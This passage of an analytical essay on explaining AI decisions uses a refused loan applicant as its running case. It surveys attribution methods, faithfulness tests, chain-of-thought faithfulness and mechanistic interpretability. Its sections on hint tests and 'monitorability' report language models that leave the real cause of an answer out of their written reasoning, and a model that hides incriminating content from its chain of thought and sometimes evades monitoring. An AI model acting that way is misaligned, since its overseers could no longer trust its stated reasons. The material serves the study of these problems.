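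Another test is to run several explanation methods on the same decision and compare the results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work, and 21 said they had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

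Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP, on four datasets. One network used seven facts about each defendant in the COMPAS data. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two methods ranked these facts in roughly opposite orders for several defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on a set of German loan applicants, which had twenty facts per person. On a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On images, LIME and SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored large patches, while two gradient methods had a correlation of 0.001 when they scored single pixels.

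In a follow-up study, participants saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they may measure different things, as SHAP and the slopes did for Ruth's debts and income. But a bank that picks a method without knowing what it measures has no good grounds for telling Ruth that the method's top factor was the main reason. A bank could also run all six methods and send her only the result that suits it best.

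### Tests of faithfulness that disagree too

One way to choose between explanations is to measure how faithful each one is to the model and keep the most faithful. Two common measures use a short list of inputs that an explanation identifies as important. *Sufficiency* is how far the score drops when the network is given only those inputs, and a small drop suggests the explanation is faithful. *Comprehensiveness* is how far the score drops when those inputs are removed and the rest are kept, so here a large drop is better.

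These measures can favour different explanations. Suppose the bank's network starts every applicant at a refusal score of 0.2. It adds 0.4 if the file shows missed payments, a court judgment for debt, or both, and another 0.2 for a short time in the job. Ruth has all three, so she scores 0.8, and the bank refuses anyone with 0.5 or more.

| The explanation names | Score with only this entry | Score without this entry |
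|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Short time in job | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Missed payments do better on sufficiency, because on their own they keep the score closer to 0.8. Time in the job does better on comprehensiveness, because removing it lowers the score, whereas removing the missed payments changes nothing while the court judgment remains. Ruth needs to know that clearing both records would have lowered her score to 0.4 and got her the loan, but neither explanation includes this.

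Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third common measure can each contradict the other two about which of two explanations is more faithful. They conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. Whoever runs the test must also decide what the explanation claims about the model and which comparisons bear on that claim, and justify those decisions by the explanation's purpose. They apply this approach to the notices that US lenders must send to applicants they refuse, and find that the notices' purpose supports some choices in one bank's procedure but leaves others open.

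Other measures have similar problems. A test that deletes part of an image has to fill the gap with something, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of explanation methods depends heavily on what is used. Another measure checks whether the attributions add up to the change in the score. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out that some methods pass this automatically, because their formulas force the numbers to add up. SHAP is one of them, so a vendor could truthfully advertise a perfect result that doesn't show whether Ruth's income mattered.

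A more direct test is to change something inside a model and measure the effect. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) does this for 116 internal features, which are patterns of activity that researchers extract from a network. SHAP's ranking of the features' importance had a correlation of 0.26 to 0.28 with the size of the effects of manipulating them. The paper calls this moderate, but an auditor who relied on the ranking would be wrong about many features. In the simpler of the paper's two set-ups, SHAP did not predict whether a feature pushed the output up or down. Its correlation was −0.05, compared with 0.41 for the weights of a plain linear model.

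### Accurate networks that had not learned the rule

A deployer who relies on justification can say that none of this matters, because the bank only has to show that its network is usually right. Whether that is enough depends on how the network comes to be right. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, investigated this at the universities of Groningen and Utrecht by repeating and extending a study from 1993. They used an invented welfare benefit for pensioners who visit a spouse in hospital. A person qualifies only if all six conditions hold:

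1. She is at least 60, or he is at least 65.
2. The person has paid at least four of the last five contributions.
3. The person is the patient's spouse.
4. The person is not absent from the UK.
5. The person's capital is not above £3,000.
6. The person lives less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient is staying there, or at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient.

The networks received the 12 facts that these conditions use, mixed with 52 irrelevant numbers. They trained on 2,400 cases, half of which qualified, and then correctly classified about 99% of new cases of the same kind.

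Steging and colleagues then built tests in which five conditions always held and only the remaining one varied. A network could do well on such a test only if it had learned the one that varied. These results are for the smallest network, and the larger ones did about as well.

| Training cases | Ordinary test | Unqualified people fail exactly one condition | Only age and sex vary | Only distance and patient type vary |
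|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary | 99.0% | 72.4% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 50,000 ordinary | 99.8% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 2,400 failing exactly one condition | 96.1% | 90.5% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000 failing exactly one condition | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

The first network had learned almost nothing about age or distance. It could still score 99% because unqualified people in the ordinary data failed about four conditions on average, so a network that missed one failure usually caught another. Checking only four of the six conditions gets 98.95% of those cases right.

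The same thing happened with a real law. Dutch tort law determines when someone must pay for damage, and Steging and colleagues reduced it to ten yes-or-no facts, which allow 1,024 different cases. Networks trained on about a third of these cases were still right 98% to 99% of the time on an ordinary test. One condition for having to pay is that the act can be imputed to the person, for instance because they were at fault. In cases where only this condition failed, the correct output was 0. The largest network's average output on these cases was 0.875, so it mostly classified people as having to pay when they legally did not.

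This is a serious problem for the argument from reliability that London and others make, at least in its simplest form. The 99% figure was correct, but only for one mix of cases. People who apply for a benefit often have some idea of the rules, so many of those who don't qualify will probably fail only one condition. For a population like that, the first network's accuracy would be closer to 72%. A man of 62 who met every other condition might well receive money he was not entitled to, and officials relying on the 99% figure would have no reason to check.

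A reliabilist can answer that these special tests are just better evidence about reliability. That seems right, but Steging and colleagues could design the tests only because they already knew the six conditions. This brings back Robbins's question of why anyone who knows the right considerations needs machine learning. Ruth's bank does not know the full rule for who will repay, but it knows parts of an acceptable rule, for example that a postcode should make no difference. It can build a test for each part it knows, but for the rest it has only the model's overall accuracy.

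The experiments used tiny networks and randomly generated people, so the percentages may not carry over to a real bank. But the networks still handled age and distance badly after training on a larger set of 50,000 ordinary cases. Accuracy on those conditions rose above 97% only when the researchers also changed which cases the networks learned from.

The rules of the invented benefit are known, so researchers can also test explanations against them. Steging, Renooij and Verheij, in *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, applied LIME and SHAP to the same networks. For the network trained on 2,400 ordinary cases, SHAP ranked neither sex nor patient type among the top twenty inputs. An official who knew the rule would have noticed the omission. For the network trained on 50,000 ordinary cases, SHAP gave high values to patient type and distance, even though the network got the distance condition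 right only 64% of the time. SHAP correctly showed that the network used these inputs but gave no sign that it used them wrongly, so an official who compared the list with the law would have approved the system.

### Choosing a reason to fit the decision

A deployer could also stop trying to explain the model and look for any good-sounding reason that fits the result. *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision* (Zhou and Joachims, 2023) measured how often this would work. It used records of 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom COMPAS had scored for risk of reoffending. About four fifths of the records served as public history, and the other 1,235 were the new cases to decide.

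Four systems labelled each new defendant as high or low risk: COMPAS, one that sorted people purely by race, one with perfect foresight of who would reoffend, and one that guessed at random. The deployer had to defend each label with a statement that anyone could check. A typical statement might be that people with this charge and this number of earlier convictions reoffended significantly more often than defendants in general. Each statement could use at most two facts, and never race, age or sex. The deployer searched every allowed combination of facts and picked one that supported the label.

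| System | Labels the deployer could defend | Average agreement among cases that fit the same statement |
|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 91.5% | 67% |
| Race only | 88.2% | 61% |
| Perfect foresight | 91.7% | 66% |
| Random | 83.2% | 49% |

The deployer could have defended either label for 846 of the 1,235 defendants (68.5%), because everybody belongs to many groups. A man with no earlier convictions who faces a serious charge might belong to one group that reoffends less than average and to another that reoffends more. The deployer can truthfully cite whichever group supports its label. Zhou and Joachims also let the deployer search all the combinations without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some of the differences it cited were probably due to chance.

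They then asked whether an auditor who saw every case could catch the system that used only race. In one attempt, shown in the last column of the table, the auditor finds all the defendants each statement fits and calculates what percentage of them received the same label. The race-only system scores 61%, but even a system with perfect foresight scores 66%, because two facts about a defendant can't determine whether they will reoffend. A low score might therefore mean that the deployer is hiding something or only that its reasons are short.

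In a different audit that worked better, Zhou and Joachims allowed statements of up to three facts and compared the results with and without race. Including race raised agreement from 62% to 92% for the race-only system, but by less than two percentage points for COMPAS. An auditor could run this test using only the decisions and the facts of each case, without any reasons from the deployer.

Zhou and Joachims present their result as a warning about the right to an explanation, but the statements in their experiment don't describe what caused a label, so they are attempts at justification, as the paper calls them. The result is in one way worse for justification than for explanation. If the bank tells Ruth that her debts caused the refusal, somebody with access to the network can test this by changing the debts in its input. If the bank tells her that people with debts like hers often default,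 the statement stays true whatever the network did. Explanations still offer limited protection, because a deployer can also make an explanation method show harmless factors, as Zhou and Joachims note from earlier research.

In another way, the experiment tests only a poor kind of justification, because it has no standard set in advance for which comparison counts when two conflict. With such a standard, each defendant would have only one defensible label, and the race-only system would violate the standard in many cases. The result is therefore strong evidence against letting a deployer choose its reasons case by case, but much weaker evidence against a file like the one Ruth's bank prepared.

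### Reasons that language models write

Language models can give their reasons in ordinary sentences. Many write a *chain of thought*, a passage of step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. This resembles the rules that MYCIN printed, but those were the rules MYCIN used to reach its conclusions. A language model produces its chain of thought with the same opaque network that produces its answers, so the text may or may not show what led to the answer.

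Researchers test this by planting a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a typical version:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, but begin with a sentence such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C", where C is a random option that the model did not choose.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to C.
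4. Check whether its written reasoning mentions the professor.

The second step is a causal test, like rerunning Ruth's application with a different postcode. If the hint changed the answer but does not appear in the reasoning, the reasoning omits a cause.

Turpin and colleagues popularised this kind of test in 2023. They found, according to *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), that models picked answers because of superficial cues in the question and then wrote reasoning that rationalised those answers. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models, which learn to write long chains of thought before answering. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), these models revealed their use of a hint in only 1% to 20% of the cases where they used one.

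Newer figures are higher but vary widely. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested twelve models whose weights are publicly available and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The models and hints differed from those used in 2025, so the higher figures do not clearly show an improvement. The scoring method also affects the rate. The overall rate in *Lie to Me* was 69.7% when one program judged whether a text acknowledged the hint and 82.6% when another did.

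The results also depend on which text the researchers read. Many reasoning models produce a long working text and then a shorter answer for the user. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines how the two diverge, and an earlier study that *Lie to Me* cites suggests that the working text may be more faithful. A bank that keeps only the final letter to Ruth may therefore be discarding the better evidence.

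*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For instance, the hint might lead a model to consider option C more seriously, and the steps it then writes might be what leads it to choose C. The paper's experiments used fairly small models, so it is unclear how often this happens in the largest ones. Even if the reasoning is faithful in this sense, a reader would not learn from it that the professor's opinion had changed the answer.

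Some of the switches may also be accidental. Suppose a model changes its answer on 9% of four-option questions when asked again without the hint, and picks each of the other three options equally often. It would then switch to the hinted option 3% of the time by chance. If 30% of its answers switch to the hinted option when the hint is present, the professor's hint didn't cause about one in ten of those switches, and reasoning that doesn't mention him is accurate in those cases.

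Other researchers cut the written reasoning short, insert mistakes or reword it, and see whether the answer changes. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* reports that models in one such study could still reach the correct answer after early stopping and added errors, so the written steps cannot have been necessary in those cases. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* describes a more recent study, which found that corrupting a step stopped having any effect between 70% and 85% of the way through the text.

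### Unfaithful reasoning that is still a good argument

All of these tests concern causes, so they do not show whether the reasoning is a good justification. Suppose Ruth's bank has a language model review her application, and the file includes a note that the branch manager expects a refusal. The model recommends refusing her when the note is in the file, but recommends the loan when it is removed. Its written reasoning leaves out the note and gives a different reason, that her monthly repayments exceed her income.

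If the repayments exceed Ruth's income, and the bank's policy rules out such loans, then the reasoning justifies the refusal. The reasoning is still an unfaithful explanation, because the note changed the decision. If the repayments are lower than her income, the reasoning fails as a justification too. A hint test would give the same result in both cases, because it only checks whether the text mentions the note. To tell the cases apart, somebody has to check her bank statements and the policy.

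In published hint tests, the reasoning is often both unfaithful and unsound. When a model's first answer was correct, the random hint points to a wrong answer, so the argument for that answer must be flawed. The tests' design produces this overlap, so it does not show that unfaithful reasoning is usually unsound.

A sound argument may still not be enough for Ruth. If another applicant with the same repayments gets a loan because nobody put a note in his file, the bank has treated similar cases differently, even though its letter to Ruth is true. If the note had mentioned her race instead of the manager's opinion, the bank's refusal would have had a forbidden cause.

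### The decline in monitorability

One way to find such causes is to look for signs of them in the chain of thought. Researchers call a model *monitorable* to the extent that a person or program can do this successfully. *Lie to Me* describes a study that distinguishes monitorability from faithfulness, because a model's reasoning can look faithful and still leave out key factors.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. The overview gives no figures for the decline, but The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's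 technical documentation as calling it a "substantial decrease".

OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol did, and that it has found no evidence of hidden messages in Astra's reasoning. A model can therefore behave better overall while its written reasoning becomes less useful as evidence. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

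The trend may continue for technical reasons. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so that a model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Several safety experts told the magazine they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the idea so far that nobody can read any of a model's reasoning steps.

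The hint test would still work on such a model, because its second step needs only the model's answers. Ruth's bank could remove the manager's note from her file, rerun the review several times, and see whether the recommendation changed.

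## How far the causal path inside a network can be traced

Rerunning Ruth's file without the manager's note would show whether the note changed the recommendation, but not what happened inside the network in between. According to premise 1, nobody can recover that part of the path for a large network in a form a person could use. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks, are trying to recover it by changing values inside the network and observing the effects. Since 2025, they have confirmed some of the steps in commercial language models.

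### Copying a value from one run to another

In the basic experiment, a researcher runs the network on one input and records one of its internal values. She then runs it on a second input, overwrites the same value with the recorded one, and lets the computation continue. If this changes the network's output for the second input, the value has a causal effect on that output.

In the toy loan network from the first section, node A computes income minus debts, and node B computes income plus time in job, minus 6. Negative results become zero, and the bank lends if A + B is at least 1. Both nodes are zero for Ruth. Suppose another applicant, Omar, has an income of 7, debts of 5 and a time in job of 2, so his A is 2 and his B is 3.

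| Run | A | B | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0 | 0 | 0 | Refuse |
| Ruth, with Omar's A | 2 | 0 | 2 | Lend |
| Ruth, with Omar's B | 0 | 3 | 3 | Lend |
| Omar | 2 | 3 | 5 | Lend |
| Omar, with Ruth's A | 0 | 3 | 3 | Lend |
| Omar, with Ruth's B | 2 | 0 | 2 | Lend |
| Omar, with both of Ruth's values | 0 | 0 | 0 | Refuse |

Either of Omar's values would get Ruth the loan. But if a researcher overwrote just one of them in Omar's own run, he would still be approved, because the other node is enough by itself. A researcher who tested one node at a time would conclude that neither caused his approval. The drop in his score, from 5 to 3 or 2, might make the researcher doubt that conclusion, but if the last node capped every score at 1, the score would not change at all.

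The definition of a cause in the first section covers groups of factors, so it correctly identifies A and B together as the cause of Omar's approval. Finding the group is the hard part. Two nodes make only one pair, but a million internal values make about 500 billion pairs and far more groups of three.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) often found several mechanisms in a language model working in parallel towards the same output. They argue that a mechanism can be important even if the output would have been the same without it.

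### When a short summary is true

Someone who claims to know how a network works normally offers a summary with a few steps. *Causal abstraction* is a way to test whether such a summary is true. The researcher writes the summary as a small causal model and matches each of its variables to values inside the network. The summary is true if changing a variable in the small model always has the same result as changing the matching values in the network.

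A summary of the toy network needs two yes-or-no variables. P is whether income exceeds debts, and Q is whether income plus time in job exceeds 6. The bank lends if either answer is yes. The mapping reads P from node A and Q from node B, and counts any value above zero as a yes. Let *N*(*x*, A ← *s*) be the network's decision on applicant *x* after the researcher copies in node A's value from applicant *s*, and let *M*(*x*, P ← *s*) be the summary's decision after the matching change. The summary has to satisfy

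*N*(*x*, A ← *s*) = *M*(*x*, P ← *s*)

for every pair of applicants, and the same must hold for B and Q and for both nodes at once. It does, because the inputs are whole numbers. Two whole numbers that cannot be negative add up to at least 1 exactly when one of them is at least 1. The summary leaves out how large A and B are, and that never affects the decision. In bigger networks researchers test a sample of pairs and report the percentage that match.

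A rule can match every decision a network makes and still fail this test, because it can be wrong about how the network reaches those decisions. Under another rule for the toy network, an applicant gets the loan if her income is above the lower of two hurdles, which are her debts and 6 minus her time in the job. This rule agrees with the network on all 1,331 possible applicants. But neither node contains the lower hurdle, so the researcher has nothing in the middle of the network to change.

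### Anthropic's circuit tracing

Language models don't have nodes as tidy as A and B. A single node often responds to many unrelated things, which makes it nearly useless as a step in an explanation. In March 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a method for getting around this. Ameisen and colleagues describe how it works:

1. **Build a replacement model.** Train a large set of new units, called features, to reproduce what the network's ordinary layers produce. The training penalises the features for being active, so only a few respond at a time, and a feature often turns out to stand for something recognisable, such as Texas.
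2. **Correct it for one prompt.** Add an error term wherever the replacement differs from the original. Copy the original's *attention*, the part of the network that moves information between words, without trying to explain it.
3. **Draw an attribution graph.** Connect each active feature to the later features it feeds. The strength of a connection is the first feature's activity multiplied by the weight between the two. Remove the weak connections and group similar features by hand.
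4. **Test the graph on the original network.** Suppress or swap a group of features and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is needed because the graph describes the replacement, which may reach the same output by a different route. LIME has a similar weakness because it also explains a second model, but the replacement has to imitate the original layer by layer, not only in its final output. The copy is still far from perfect. For a small test model, the largest replacement on its own chose the same next word as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts that excluded easy ones.

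*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features. Given the start of a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin. The graph showed a shortcut from Dallas to Austin, consistent with memorisation, but also a route through Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features, the model answered Sacramento.

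One of their examples is close to the decisions that Babic and colleagues write about. The prompt described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in her upper right abdomen, a mild headache and high blood pressure, and the model had to choose one more symptom to ask about. It chose disturbed vision. The graph contained features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt did not mention. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model instead asked about loss of appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem, the other diagnosis in the graph. They had therefore found an internal step and shown that it affected the model's choice. However, they had chosen a textbook case. In another example, about a man with swollen ankles and shortness of breath, they could not tell from the graph whether the model had compared the two likely diagnoses.

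Addition gave the clearest picture, because researchers can check what a feature does on every two-digit sum. To add 36 and 59, the model does two calculations at once. One estimates the sum at about 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. Only 95 fits both results. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, the model output 98, as if the last digits were 9 and 9. Suppressing the features for the final 9 should likewise have produced 92, but the model output 91. The tests therefore confirmed the outline of the account but not every detail.

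When asked how it had got 95, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. The researchers could see that it had used a different method. Planted-hint tests detect the same kind of mismatch from outside the network, without showing the method used. The model's answer is a false explanation of how it got 95, but it still justifies the result because the school method proves that 36 + 59 is 95.

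### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are the successes, and they warn that even these capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Sometimes they had to push a group of features well beyond its normal range to get the predicted effect, which they take as a sign that they had found only part of the mechanism.

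Ameisen and colleagues also tested many of the graphs together. The strength of the link between two features had a correlation of 0.72 with how much switching off the first affected the second, which is good evidence for individual links. But errors accumulate over a long path. Changes to the replacement model and to the original had similar effects one layer later, but the effects diverged considerably after many layers.

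The biggest gap in the March method was attention. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that Claude chose option B because a feature marked B as correct. It did not show how Claude had worked out that 1945 was the right year, which was the part that needed explaining. In Ruth's case, a graph like this might show only that a "bad risk" feature led to a refusal, not why that feature was active.

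*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) added explanations of attention to the graphs. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software that lets people outside the company do this kind of work on models whose weights are public. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have published replications and extensions on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts the graphs.

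### Swapping a thought the model never writes down

A newer method looks for something narrower than the whole path, namely the unspoken concepts that a model uses on the way to an answer. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it in July 2026. They measure how a small change to the values in one layer affects the values just before the output, and average this over 1,000 prompts:

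*J*(*ℓ*) = average of ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*(*ℓ*).

Here *h*(*ℓ*) is the list of values at layer *ℓ*, and *h*(final) is the list from which the model picks its next word. Combining *J* with the model's table for turning final values into words gives each word in the vocabulary a direction among the internal values. Moving the values along the direction for "spider" makes the model more likely, on average, to say "spider" at some point. Researchers can use these directions to read which words a layer is close to producing, and to swap one for another.

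Researchers asked Claude for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the middle layers, although neither the question nor the answer contained the word. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in those layers, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 similar two-step questions, the swap produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

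The direction for "ant" might already contain some "6", in which case the swap would insert the answer directly. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping the answers themselves. Those swaps took effect later in the network, which fits a model that identifies the animal first and then retrieves its number of legs. They also tried the same swap on different questions, and replacing France with China changed the capital, the language and the continent as expected. However, across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps worked in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They mostly failed where the original concept had been faint.

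Their most useful result for an auditor is that a concept detectable inside the model can cause its output on one task but not on another. When the researchers gave the model passages in Spanish, "Spanish" appeared in the middle layers whatever the task. When they swapped it for "French" and asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. When they made the same swap and asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish.

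Conversely, a model broke its lines at the right width without any number appearing in the readout, and swapping the numbers made no difference. When the researchers asked the model for the width, the numbers appeared and swapping them changed the answer.

Suppose Ruth's bank has a language model review applications, and an auditor finds the word "immigrant" in the model's middle layers. To learn whether it affected the decision, the auditor has to replace it and check whether the decision changes. Not finding the word wouldn't clear the bank, since the model may be using the same information in a form this method cannot read. The readable part accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's internal values, and the method is designed to find concepts that fit into a single vocabulary entry. Anthropic developed the method on its own models, though Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces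 a small example on an open model.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

An intervention can confirm one account of how a network works without ruling out others. To find out how many other accounts there are, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two inner layers of three nodes each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute this by checking that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. It could also check whether only the first is true or only the second is true, and accept either case.

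The researchers first looked for *circuits*, parts of the network that carry out the computation, by deleting pieces and keeping whatever still gave the right answers by itself. They found 85 circuits, each with about 536 possible readings of what its nodes were doing, for a total of some 45,500. They then worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network where each one passed every intervention test. Both algorithms passed, in 159 ways altogether.

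The median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the network's inner layers grew from two nodes to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but the improvement levelled off after four tasks. A larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

Some of this multiplicity comes from the deletion test. In Omar's case, node A and node B are each enough for an approval, so deleting one or the other reveals two "circuits" for the same decision. The two don't contradict each other, because the test shows which nodes could produce the approval alone, whereas the network used both. Méloux and colleagues accept that stricter tests might help, such as requiring an explanation to account for every internal value or show that the ones it leaves out make no difference. But the 159 mappings had already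 passed intervention tests. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't work either, because in their experiments simplicity did not single one out.

They also consider whether an explanation has to be unique. Classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world in different terms but give the same predictions. Physicists don't take this to mean that they have failed to explain how a ball falls. Likewise, an explanation of a network might be good enough if people can use it to predict and control what the network does, even if other explanations work too.

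Whether this reply works for Ruth depends on her question. If she asks whether lower debts would have got her the loan, it doesn't matter that the network has several correct accounts, because they all reproduce its decisions and so must give the same answer. But if she asks whether the network worked out her ethnicity from her postcode and then used it, the accounts may disagree. One might include an "ethnicity" step while an equally successful one goes straight from postcode to score. More testing might not settle which is right, and the law may treat the two cases differently.

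Makelov and colleagues, as reported by Méloux and colleagues, argue that an intervention can activate a pathway that normally lies dormant. The output then changes, and the researcher wrongly concludes that the pathway was responsible all along. Wu and colleagues replied that the criticized method still predicts and controls the output. That may be enough for an engineer who wants to steer a model, but Ruth wants to know what happened in her case, and a dormant pathway played no part in that. Copying in values from a real applicant, as in the table above, is safer than pushing a value far outside its usual range.

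All these experiments used tiny networks, and large language models may behave differently. Méloux and colleagues answer that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

### A mapping that does the work itself

Causal abstraction has its own weak point, the mapping. The rule about the lower of two hurdles failed because neither node contained that number. Someone could make the rule pass by choosing the two input entries for debts and time in job instead, and letting the mapping calculate the lower hurdle from them. If a researcher then replaces Ruth's two entries with Omar's, the network and the rule will always agree, so the rule passes even though the network never calculated the lower hurdle.

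Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that under reasonable assumptions any network can pass as an implementation of any algorithm if the mapping between the two can be arbitrarily complicated. They also find mappings under which language models with random weights, which could not do the task at all, perfectly match an algorithm for it.

Most researchers avoid the problem by using only linear mappings, which can do little more than add up weighted values. Sutter and colleagues object that this relies on an assumption about how networks store information, which does not follow from causal abstraction itself. Linear mappings will miss anything a network stores in a more complicated way, but if researchers allow more complicated mappings to catch it, they have no principled way to decide how complicated the mappings may be.

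This objection is serious when researchers search for a mapping until one fits, but it is much weaker against the spider experiment. Gurnee and colleagues calculated their directions from general text before asking about legs, so the mapping could not have been fitted to the answers. A researcher who has to fit a mapping can repeat the procedure on a scrambled copy of the network, as Adebayo and colleagues did for heat maps. If the mapping fits the scrambled copy just as well, its fit is no evidence about the real network. Sutter and colleagues themselves conclude that causal abstraction is not enough without assumptions about how models encode information, so researchers may still be able to use it if they state and test their assumptions.

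### Models that need no tracing

A bank could also avoid the problem by using a model that people can read. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). Like Babic and Cohen, Rudin points out that an explanation that always matched a black box could replace it, so the explanations people get must sometimes be wrong. An explanation that is right 90% of the time misleads people in the other 10% of cases, and they can't tell which cases those are.

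Rudin thinks the common objection that readable models are less accurate is a myth when the data come as a table of meaningful entries, like a loan application. One of her examples is a rule list that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. In Broward County data, this list was about as accurate as COMPAS, which can use more than 130 pieces of information. The example shows that a complicated system may be unnecessary, but it provides little evidence about deep learning, because COMPAS is a trade secret and not a deep network.

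Rudin argues more generally that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and that if there are a great many of them, at least one is likely to be simple. If the bank can pick a readable model at the outset, it doesn't have to decide which of several accounts of a network is true. The toy network is an extreme case, since the bank could replace it with one sentence, "lend if income exceeds debts or if income plus time in job exceeds 6", without changing any applicant's decision.

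The evidence on tabular data mostly supports her. *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?* (Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux, 2022) compared methods on 45 datasets and found that models built from decision trees did better than deep networks on tables of around 10,000 rows. People sometimes wrongly cite this as a victory for interpretable models. The winning models combine hundreds of trees, and nobody can follow those from input to output either.

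Kruschel and colleagues (2025) ran the more relevant comparison in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*. They tested seven kinds of additive model, which give each input its own curve and add up the results:

score = *f*₁(income) + *f*₂(debts) + *f*₃(time in job) + …

Ruth could look at the curve for debts and see how many points she had lost because of hers. Across 20 datasets and 68,500 runs, the researchers found no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. An additive model would have trouble with the toy network, in which the effect of income depends on debts, although some versions allow a few extra terms for pairs of inputs.

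Deep learning has since improved on tabular data as well. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann and colleagues (2025) trained a network on millions of artificial tables that then beat carefully tuned tree models on real tables with up to 10,000 rows. A bank that gave up deep networks in 2019 because they had no advantage might find that they have one now, but it would have to measure the difference on its own data, as Ruth's bank did when it compared its network with a scorecard.

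A short list of rules about pixels cannot compete with a deep network at reading scans, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin and others have instead tried to make part of how a deep network classifies images understandable. Their best-known network, from *This Looks Like That* (2019), identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs. It can report that a wing resembles the wing of a certain species, but a deep network still judges the resemblance. Hoffmann and colleagues (2021) showed that altering a photograph too slightly for a person to notice could make such a network match a bird's head to another bird's stomach.

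Others build networks that are easier to trace. Gao and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained language models in which nearly all the weights were zero, so each node had only a few connections. For simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of mark, they isolated circuits small enough for a person to read. These models are less capable than ordinary ones of the same size, so the trade-off between interpretability and capability, which Rudin disputes for tabular data, seems to exist for language, at least for now.

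An interpretable model can still be unacceptable. Amsterdam piloted one for checking welfare applications and found that it was biased, though people could at least see what the model did with each entry.

### What stands in the way

If premise 1 means that tracing is impossible in principle, it is false. Anyone with the weights can see and change any step of the computation. Researchers have identified particular steps, predicted what changing them would do, and been right often enough to rule out luck.

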